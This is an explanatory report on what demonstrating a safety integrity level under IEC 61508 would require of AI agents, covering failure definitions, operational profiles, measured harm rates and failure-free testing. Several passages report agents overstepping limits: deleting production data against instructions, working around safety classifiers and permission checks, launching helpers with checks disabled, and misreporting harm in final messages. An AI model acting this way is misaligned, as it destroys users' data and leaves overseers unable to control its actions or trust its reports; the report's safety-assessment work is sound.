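# What a safety integrity level for AI agents would require to be demonstrated

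## What is a safety integrity level, and what does it ask to be shown?

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade for a protective function in industrial equipment. It limits how often the function may fail in a way that could hurt someone. IEC 61508 defines four grades, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. It is a standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment working correctly when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first parts in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. Chemical plants, railways and machine builders follow this standard or versions adapted to their industries.

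An AI agent is a system that uses a learned model to choose and carry out actions over several steps with limited human direction. Examples include a self-driving car and a language model that edits a company's software and then runs it. IEC 61508 was developed around ordinary programs, which follow instructions that someone wrote, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. Whether an agent could qualify for a SIL, and what its makers would have to show, depends on how ordinary equipment qualifies for one.

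### A valve on a pressure vessel

In a chemical plant, a pipe feeds a steel vessel, and a control system normally holds the vessel's pressure steady. Occasionally the control system fails and the pressure climbs, so a separate device has to shut a valve on the feed pipe before the vessel bursts. Shutting that valve is a safety function, a specified action that brings or keeps equipment in a safe state when a particular hazard arises. The device consists of a pressure sensor, a small computer that compares the reading with a limit, and the valve.

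Suppose the control system lets the pressure run away about once in ten years, and a burst would probably kill somebody. Suppose also that the plant's owner and the regulator will tolerate one such accident in 3,000 years. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), an early draft of the standard's fifth part, links these figures with one inequality:

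PFD ≤ F_t / F_np

F_t is the tolerable frequency of the accident, and F_np is its frequency with no protection in place. PFD is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed, averaged over time. In this example, the maximum PFD is (1/3,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/300, or about 0.0033. The valve may therefore fail to shut on at most one demand in 300, a requirement that falls in the SIL 2 band.

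F_np is a fact about the plant and F_t is a social judgement, so neither describes the valve. The factors IEC lists for setting F_t include regulators' guidelines, the law, industry standards and agreements between the parties involved. The level is therefore a requirement that the engineers know before they choose a valve.

Real studies involve more factors. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) describes a compressor where excess pressure in the pipework could release gas, and an explosion could kill two people. The plant's control system would fail about 0.1 times a year. The gas would ignite in perhaps one case in ten, since the building had explosion-proof equipment. Staff spent at most 20 minutes a day inside, which is 1/72 of the time. Multiplying the three gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ fatal explosions a year, against a target of 10⁻⁷.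 The protective function therefore had to fail in no more than about 7 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, which is SIL 3. The calculation included no risk reduction for alarms, because an operator would have had no time to act on one.

Without the credit for ignition and for empty rooms, meeting the same target would require a PFD of 10⁻⁶, ten times lower than the lowest figure that IEC 61508 lets anyone claim for a single electronic protection system. Much of the safety in the compressor building therefore came from things other than the device with the SIL.

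High levels are also rare. Assessors looked at 300 functions on an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues call reasonably typical, and found that 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. Foord and colleagues take a requirement for SIL 3 or SIL 4 as a sign that the plant needs redesign, and advise checking whether the design relies too heavily on its protective system.

### Four levels on two scales

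The valve goes years between demands, but a car's steering operates continuously, so demands on it can't sensibly be counted. IEC 61508 therefore uses two scales with the same four level names. If demands come no more than about once a year, the measure is the probability of failure on demand. For functions that are needed more often or operate continuously, it is the dangerous failure rate per hour, which is the expected number of dangerous failures in an hour of operation. A dangerous failure is one that can lead to harm, rather than one that only stops the work.

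| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour | Rough mean time to failure at that hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 years |
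| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 years |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. Foord and colleagues added this factor and the last column, and they find both easier to use than the official bands.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on both the failure rate and how often the equipment is tested. A valve can seize without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. If it seizes at a rate λ and operators test it at intervals of T, a seized valve goes undetected for an average of T/2, so its PFD is about λT/2. A valve that seizes once in 150 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of 1/300, just enough for the vessel above. Testing the same valve every two years would double its PFD.

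Foord and colleagues extend this to a seemingly paradoxical result, in which one device in one plant has two levels. The device fails on average once in 50 years and guards against two hazards. The first hazard arises 25 times a year, so its level depends on the device's hourly failure rate, which is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, or SIL 1. The second arises once in ten years. Demands from the first hazard act as tests of the device, one every 0.04 years, so the PFD for the second hazard is 0.04 ÷ (2 × 50) = 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3.

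So a level belongs to a safety function, not to a piece of equipment. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that software takes its level from the function it serves, and if engineers cannot separate the relevant part from the rest of the program, the rest takes on that level too. A "SIL 2 language model" would have no meaning under the standard. Someone would first have to specify what the agent must do or refrain from doing, in response to which hazard, and how often that hazard arises. They would also have to choose the scale. An agent that steers a vehicle falls under the hourly measure, while one that steps in only to veto a rare and dangerous command might fall under the other.

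### Random and systematic failure

Equipment can fail because a part wears out or breaks, as when a spring fatigues, a contact corrodes or a chip burns out. IEC 61508 calls this random hardware failure. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, translates the term as "your kit breaks". No one can predict when a given valve will seize, but a large population of valves seizes at a steady rate. Engineers can look up the failure rates of the parts and combine them using the rules of probability.

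Every other failure is systematic. The 2010 edition defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documents. Suppose an engineer typed the pressure limit for the vessel as 61 bar where the drawing had 16. The valve works and the computer follows its program, but the vessel bursts. It would burst again even if every part were replaced with an identical one. The notes to the definition, which Ladkin reproduces, add that anyone can bring about such a failure at will by recreating its cause. They also say that every failure of a safety-related system must belong to one class or the other, so even an error that is hard to explain has to fit one of the two.

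The two classes of failure need different remedies. Adding a second valve to the same pipe works very well against seizing. If each valve fails in one call out of 300, and they fail independently, both fail in one call out of 90,000, which on paper raises the protection from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The second valve does nothing about the mistyped limit, because both valves act only at 61 bar. IEC states that identical redundant channels control random hardware failures very effectively but are of little use against systematic ones. When one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Two copies of one learned model that check each other's work are vulnerable to this, because they share whatever blind spots training left.

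This is why the standard treats hardware and software differently. For hardware, the assessor calculates a number and compares it with the band. For systematic failures, IEC concedes that it may be possible to estimate an average rate, but the distribution is hard to predict, so designers must rely on judgement about which techniques best prevent mistakes. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the functional-safety consultancy exida, says the committee reasoned that the failure-rate calculation should exclude systematic failures because a design change could fix them permanently.

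The software part of the standard lists development methods in tables instead of setting a failure rate, and marks them as recommended or highly recommended depending on the SIL. At higher SILs, developers must apply more of these methods or justify omitting them. Statistical testing is one of the many methods listed, and is "highly recommended" for validation only at SIL 4.

A level thus combines two requirements. For the valve on the vessel, the plant's owner needs a calculation showing that worn-out parts will make the function fail in fewer than one call in 100, as SIL 2 requires, or one in 300 to meet this plant's own target. The owner also needs records showing that the people who specified the limit and wrote the program used methods fit for SIL 2, but nobody has to measure the program's failure rate.

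Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd. The safety function carries a reliability requirement, and if bad software can defeat the function, then the software must meet some share of that requirement whether or not anyone checks. They think demonstrating this should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so to an assessor's satisfaction. The omission is partly practical, because the amount of failure-free running needed for the upper levels soon becomes unmanageable. The standard is also inconsistent, since a clause in its software part makes testing the main means of validating software. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter, calls this clause astonishing for software that must be so reliable. The standard largely assumes that its prescribed methods deliver something like the rates in the table, although whether they do is an empirical question.

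### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its grades are automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. Engineers assign a grade by rating each hazardous event on three factors, rather than by dividing one frequency by another. The factors are severity of injury, how often the car is in a situation where the event matters, and controllability, meaning how easily the driver or others involved could still avoid harm. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any one lowers the grade by one. In a car with no driver, only other people on or near the road can count towards controllability.

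As in IEC 61508, the numerical targets apply to hardware, and software has to satisfy tables of methods. The usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C.

Comparisons with AI go wrong most often when they draw on aviation. Regulators of large passenger aircraft set a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions, such as the total loss of flight control. The target applies to an aircraft system as a whole. Nobody has tested flight software and found that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and regulators do not require it, but this is easy to assume because 10⁻⁹ is also the lower limit of the SIL 4 band.

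Flight software comes under a separate document, DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. It has five levels, from E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. The level determines which objectives the developers must meet. Level A has 71, including tests that exercise every condition in the program's decisions and show that each can change the outcome on its own. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote RTCA's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". RTCA also rules out using the levels in a system safety assessment the way one uses hardware failure rates. The figure of 10⁻⁹ is a target for the aircraft, so it is a mistake for a paper on AI to present it as a reliability that aviation has shown for its software and that AI should match.

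The standard for flight software is still demanding. Aviation relies on requirements for the development process even more openly than IEC 61508 does, and an AI developer who wanted to follow that precedent would need an equivalent of those 71 objectives.

### Why a learned model's errors look random

If a learned model replaces the small computer, its errors can fit every part of the definition of a systematic failure. For example, a driverless warehouse truck might use a camera and a trained network to detect people, for whom it must stop. The network's parameters are fixed once training ends, so it always returns the same answer for the same image. If it misses a person crouching beside a pallet in shiny wrapping, it will miss that person every time the scene recurs. Cleaning the lens or replacing the processor will not help. Somebody has to retrain the network or change the design around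 it.

Language models complicate this a little, because most of them choose each next word by a random draw from a set of likely ones. An agent built on such a model may delete the wrong database one day and handle the identical request correctly the next. No hardware has degraded, so the failure is still systematic under the standard, which classes every failure other than a random hardware failure as systematic. The chance of a bad draw comes from training and design, and maintenance will not lower it.

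Yet from the warehouse floor the truck's mistakes arrive without pattern. The cause lies in the world's supply of situations and not in the network. Nobody knows in advance when a person will crouch beside that sort of pallet, and nobody has a list of the other scenes that would trip the network up. Daniels and Tudor quote the same reasoning from a later version of Ladkin and Littlewood's work. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur exactly, but people are uncertain when the circumstances will arise, and this uncertainty is what lets one speak of a probability. In symbols, the probability of failure on demand is

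p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

where the sum runs over all situations x, P(x) is the chance that a given demand presents situation x, and f(x) is the chance of a dangerous failure in it. For the truck's network f(x) is 0 or 1. For a language model that draws at random it can lie anywhere between.

The probability distribution P(x) of the situations a system meets in use is called its operational profile. The failure probability depends on this profile as much as on the model. Suppose the network's only weakness is the crouching scene, which makes up one in 20,000 encounters at one warehouse and one in 200 at another, where every pallet has shiny wrapping. The same truck with the same network is then a hundred times more likely to hit someone at the second warehouse for each person it meets. A failure probability therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated operational profile.

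Estimating p also requires what testers call an oracle, a way to decide whether each test run passed or failed. This is simple for the valve, because testers only need to check whether it closed in time. Ladkin and Littlewood make any statistical claim conditional on catching every failure and raising no false alarms. But an agent that reorganises a firm's files may do damage that surfaces weeks later, or that two competent reviewers disagree about.

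Daniels and Tudor reject the statistical treatment of software failure for most purposes. The mathematics usually requires the chance of success to be the same on every run, and they show how easily this condition is violated. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run faultlessly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 is certain to succeed on every run until the overflow makes it certain to fail. The same objection applies to agents. Many of them carry notes or altered files from one task into the next, so the thousandth task may not resemble the first.

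The disagreement is narrower than the tone suggests. Ladkin and Littlewood also hold that developers who merely "put in the numbers" from past operation will usually go wrong, and they insist that the future profile be identical to the past one. Daniels and Tudor list the same condition among the method's limitations. The two pairs disagree about how often real software can meet the conditions, but neither disputes that the errors are systematic. The leap-year program shows that the profile has to include the date, and that a tester who leaves out something the software responds to has measured the wrong p.

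The process half of a SIL is also hard to apply to a trained network, because the methods in the software tables suit programs that people specify, write and read line by line. A network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, accepts that the techniques for building AI are very different from those the safety standards recommend, and that developers will have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments.

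IEC is revising the standard with this in mind. Voting on the general part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists, among the changes, a clarification of how AI falls within the standard's scope. Another change distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" a component has achieved, which is a grade of confidence in how its makers built it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

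A 2025 draft of one part of IEC 61508, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, sorts AI into "software technology classes", following the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II is AI for which those standards fall short, but for which people can identify additional methods that would be sufficient. Class III is AI for which no such methods can be identified. Under the draft, IEC 61508 would apply directly to class I, but to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification for AI.

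## What would count as a dangerous failure of an AI agent, and how often do agents fail now?

Stating a failure rate for an AI agent requires first settling which hazard matters, how to count exposure to it, what operational profile to assume, and who bears the harm. These were easy to settle for the valve on the pressure vessel. The hazard was a burst, exposure was counted in years of plant operation, the operational profile was how often the control system let the pressure run away, and the people who worked nearby bore the harm.

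Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this kind of definition does not yet transfer to agents. An agent can reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet, and the software and data around it keep changing. Pan, Hong and Xie are more hopeful about the established methods in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), provided that each claim comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence about the exact configuration in use. These conditions can be met if the agent's job is narrow enough.

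### An agent that looks after databases

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its databases. The agent answers queries, adds columns and clears out old records, but it must never delete production data (the live records the business depends on) without approval. A failure like this happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, even though the user had told it to change nothing without permission.

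Defining a dangerous failure as any deletion command sent to a production system would include harmless commands and miss other dangerous failures. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that ran DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table, on production systems. Both times the target was a scratch table that the developer had made shortly before and meant to rebuild, and reviewers found the commands authorised and harmless.

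*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite error in a reconstruction of the Replit incident. An agent has to fix a bug in a demo application. If it checks the fix by running the test suite, as is normal, the tests recreate a table in a database they share with the live site. This wipes 1,206 production records, although the agent has typed no deletion command.

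The definition therefore has to cover both the data and the approval: a dangerous failure is any task that leaves production records missing when nobody approved their deletion beforehand. A script can be the oracle by comparing the database before and after the task and checking the approval log. The agent's own report can't replace this check. Wang and colleagues found that the final message from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

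*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a similar test, under which a destructive tool call is a violation if no prior authorisation was recorded. This works when the agent deletes data through a dedicated database tool that its provider has declared destructive. If the agent uses a general command line, the test can flag an unapproved command but cannot show what the command deleted.

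The company still has to decide whether a deletion counts if a backup restores the records in ten minutes, and whether the people at risk are its own staff or, say, hospital patients whose records it holds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades reversibility from fully reversible to irreversible or cascading, and "blast radius" from a single user to a whole enterprise or the public. Whoever sets a tolerable accident frequency will need the same information, though the grades do not supply that frequency. An agent that stops and asks for approval has not failed dangerously, even if work is delayed by an afternoon.

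### From tasks to hours and years

A developer could truthfully advertise very different failure figures for the same agent. Suppose the agent's probability of dangerous failure is 10⁻⁴ per task. If all copies of the agent together perform a million tasks a day, they will have 100 dangerous failures a day on average. A company that gives the agent 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year, should expect 0.73 dangerous failures a year and has roughly an even chance of at least one. If a task takes 50 actions and each carries the same risk, the probability per action is only 2 × 10⁻⁶.

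The hourly scale fits the database agent better than the scale for failure on demand, because the agent works all day and can create the hazard itself. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per task as the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is where 10⁻⁴ falls on the on-demand scale. If a task takes 15 minutes, that rate is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 40 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

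| Level | Upper limit per hour | Same limit per 15-minute task | Dangerous failures at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | one in 400 days |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | one in 40 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | one in 4 days |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 a day |
| The agent above | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 100 a day |

Failures per hour is an awkward measure for software agents. If a faster model does the same task in 90 seconds instead of 15 minutes, with the same chance of a wrongful deletion, its hourly failure rate is ten times higher, though no customer loses more data. Pan and colleagues allow exposure to be measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. For the database agent, failures are probably best measured per task in testing and per customer-year when deciding what rate is tolerable.

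The demand scale does become useful if one splits the probability in two:

p = h × q

Here h is the chance that a task contains the hazard, such as a test suite wired to the live database, and q is the chance that the agent does harm when the hazard is there. If one task in 1,000 contains the hazard and the agent does harm in one in ten of those tasks, p is 10⁻⁴. The value of h depends mostly on the company's systems, and q depends mostly on the agent. Controlled experiments on agents usually measure q, because waiting for hazards to arise naturally would take too long.

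### Open-ended work and classes of task

The database agent has one hazard. An assistant that also reads mail, makes payments and edits code would need a definition like the one above for everything it could ruin, and nobody will think of some of those things until they happen. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 publicly reported agent incidents by setting and root cause into 38 classes, 14 of which contain a single incident. The Good–Turing rule, a standard statistical estimate, uses the share of one-off observations as the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. By that rule, about 7% of further incidents would fall outside all 38 classes, even if the mix of incidents stayed the same.

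Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. One assistant shortened its record of a long conversation, lost the instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which is about agents given underspecified instructions for operations work, lists irreversible actions on production systems by products including Replit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor.

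Developers have the same difficulty in their own testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model internally saw new failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access to the model. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, considers it inevitable that some "unknown unknowns" will appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

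Dividing use into classes of task makes the operational profile explicit, though it does not complete the list of hazards. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a sample that is nine-tenths cats and 86% on one that is nine-tenths dogs, but testers using either sample get 90.7% if they weight their results by the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

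The database agent can be treated the same way, with invented numbers:

| Class of task | Share of tasks | Dangerous failures per task | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Changes to table structure | 9% | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Clearing out old records | 1% | 5 × 10⁻³ | 50 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per task, and more than four-fifths of it comes from one task in a hundred. The company could reduce the total to 10⁻⁵ by taking the clearing-out away from the agent, an option that an average over all tasks would not have shown.

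### Interval probabilities for each class

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical method called HIP-LLM. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. If each task succeeds independently with probability θ, this probability is θⁿ. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average has a 37% chance of completing the next 10,000 without a failure.

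The method divides use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. In each subdomain the assessor runs a number of tasks and counts the successes. The unknown θ of a subdomain follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability, and all subdomains in a domain share the curve's centre μ and its tightness ν. A subdomain with few tests can thus borrow evidence from its neighbours, while separate domains borrow nothing from each other. Finally the assessor weights the subdomains by how often users need them, adds them up into domains, and does the same for the domains:

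p(domain) = Σ Ω · θ and p(model) = Σ W · p(domain)

Ω and W are the shares of use.

A Bayesian calculation also needs a prior belief about μ and ν, and assessors can rarely defend a precise one, so HIP-LLM lets them give ranges. It computes the answer for the permitted combinations and reports the lowest and highest results. Take an assessor who thinks a model's reliability in reasoning lies between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express the first part as a beta distribution for μ whose two parameters run from 8 to 18 and from 2 to 4. (One corner of those ranges, 8 and 4, puts the mean at 0.67, so they admit rather more doubt than the assessor voiced.)

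They tried the method on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two coding and two reading benchmarks. The models averaged about 45% and 47% on the coding benchmarks and 90% and 77% on the reading benchmarks. These figures measure ordinary task success, since a failure meant a wrong answer. The weights came from the sizes of the datasets, not from actual use.

An assessor could replace "wrong answer" with "unapproved deletion" without changing the mathematics. Independence is harder to satisfy, because the method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools violate this assumption and need a different kind of model. The database agent can't meet the assumption in use, because its tasks all act on the same database.

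### Twelve metrics, and why safety stands apart

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents using metrics they call a working way to measure reliability, not a formal definition. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contain errors. They ran each task five times, with the models' sampling randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. They also reworded the instructions five ways, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

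| Dimension | Metrics | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same kinds of action; same order of actions; same use of resources | Outcomes vary in all models; agents choose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats; many stumble over rewording |
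| Predictability | Calibration (does 80% confidence mean 80% success?); discrimination (is confidence higher on tasks that succeed?); Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration has improved; discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken constraint; severity when one is broken | Recent models break fewer constraints; wrong charges and refunds are the commonest violation |

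Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. It improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

An agent can score high on these three dimensions and still be dangerous. Outcome consistency for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. Three successes in five runs score 0.04. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. An agent that failed the task and ruined the database in every run would therefore score 1 for outcome consistency.

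Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because serious violations are rare and averaging hides them. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, where the worst severity is 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% scores 0.99, and including that score would usually raise the agent's overall average. They instead treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. Of the twelve metrics, only the two safety metrics come close to measuring dangerous failure. However, a language model judges the violations, and running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs per model, far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

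### Measured rates of harm

An agent can complete a task and still behave unsafely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the AgentS4D benchmark, in which 66% of 6,560 runs completed the task and also triggered a predefined sign of unsafe behaviour. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, recommend counting only tasks that an agent finishes both correctly and safely. In one study they review, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks met that standard, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it shows that blocking most unsafe actions does not guarantee that most tasks are completed safely.

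Collections of incidents cannot supply a failure rate either. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), 31% of the collected coding-agent failures involved data loss, but the number of tasks that went well is missing. Wang and colleagues counted 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase might mean that agents became more dangerous or just that more people used them.

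Their experiments come closest to measuring a probability of failure on demand. They built 108 offline replications of reported incidents, nearly all with a matching control that lacked the hazard. They ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each. With the hazard present, the models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, with a 95% interval of 9% to 18%. SIL 1 requires a probability of failure on demand below 10%. Defences placed around the five models reduced their rates of harm to between 1% and 7%.

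These percentages come from situations in which some agent had already failed, so they probably overstate q for hazards in general. They also weight all 108 replications about equally, regardless of how often each situation occurs in real work. In 51 of the replications no model did harm, and in 18 all five did. This agreement suggests that using one model to check another may not work well. In the Replit reconstruction, the models deleted the production records in about half the sessions. Two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, asked for permission in that reconstruction and did no harm in three sessions each.

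Little of the harm came from random variation in the model's choices. Wang and colleagues returned to 208 harmful sessions and had the same model make its choice at the harmful step five more times. Only 14 of the sessions were rare slips.

The best evidence on how often agents take unauthorised actions in real work comes from a developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

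That ceiling is again 10⁻⁴, but per completion. A completion is normally a single response from the model, and an agent may need dozens for one task. At 50 completions a task, the ceiling becomes one task in 200, or 0.02 per hour if a task takes 15 minutes. The true figure may be far lower, or somewhat higher if the monitoring missed cases. A bypassed check becomes a dangerous failure only if it leads to harm. If bypasses occurred at the ceiling rate, the agent would stay within the SIL 1 limit only if fewer than one in 2,000 of them led to harm.

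## How much failure-free testing would each level need?

The most direct way to show that an agent meets a level is to run it on many tasks like those it will handle in use and count the dangerous failures. If there are none, the number of tasks limits how high the failure probability can plausibly be. This calculation assumes that the tasks follow the operational profile and are independent of one another, and that the oracle makes no mistakes.

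### From a clean record to a limit

Suppose the database agent wrongly deletes records with probability p on each task. It completes one task safely with probability 1 − p, and n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10⁻⁴, the chance of no failures is 5% over 30,000 tasks and 1% over 46,000. An assessor who requires 30,000 failure-free tasks will therefore pass an agent this bad, or worse, at most 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

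For any p, let α be the risk of passing a bad agent that the assessor will accept. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Since ln 20 is about 3 and ln 100 about 4.6, a claim of "below p" needs about 3/p clean tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Statisticians call the first of these the rule of three. If a function operates continuously and fails at a rate λ, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), and the same steps give 3/λ and 4.6/λ hours.

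In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) calculated how much failure-free testing each SIL would need. The figures use the upper limit of each band, which is the easiest value to meet that still qualifies for the level.

| Level | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 × 10⁸ (34,000 years) | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
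| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 × 10⁷ (3,400 years) | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 × 10⁶ (340 years) | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 3 × 10⁵ (34 years) | 4.6 × 10⁵ |

A failure probability per demand can be much faster to demonstrate than the same failure rate per hour. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a small control program that a British defence laboratory could run and check 320 times a second on one processor core. At that speed, the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence would take about four hours. Demonstrating the same rate per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

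Public safety tests of language models can support claims up to about the middle of the on-demand scale. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight sets of test questions, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gave no harmful answers to those 2,100 questions would have a harmful-answer rate below 0.14% at 95% confidence, in the SIL 2 band and just short of SIL 3. The widely used AdvBench has only 520 prompts, and a model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how often agents cause damage, uses the rule of three to set its sample size at a few hundred runs for each claim of "below 1%".

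An agent that only just meets a limit will usually fail the test for it. With 3/p tests, an agent whose true failure probability is a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its failure probability must be about one sixtieth of the limit. Most current agents would fail much earlier in the test. In the replicated incidents of Wang and colleagues, the safest model did harm in 12% of sessions. If those situations were the demands, that model would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of completing the 29 failure-free demands that the exact formula requires for SIL 1.

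### The price of one failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took up a case from the nuclear industry. A utility company wanted to show, at 99% confidence, that the software for shutting down a reactor would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This takes 4,603 clean demands. If one demand fails and the testers simply carry on, they need 6,636 in total. The same mathematics gives these totals for any limit p:

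| Failures seen | Total tests, 95% | Total tests, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 4.6/p |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 6.6/p |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 8.4/p |
| 9 | 15.7/p | 18.8/p |

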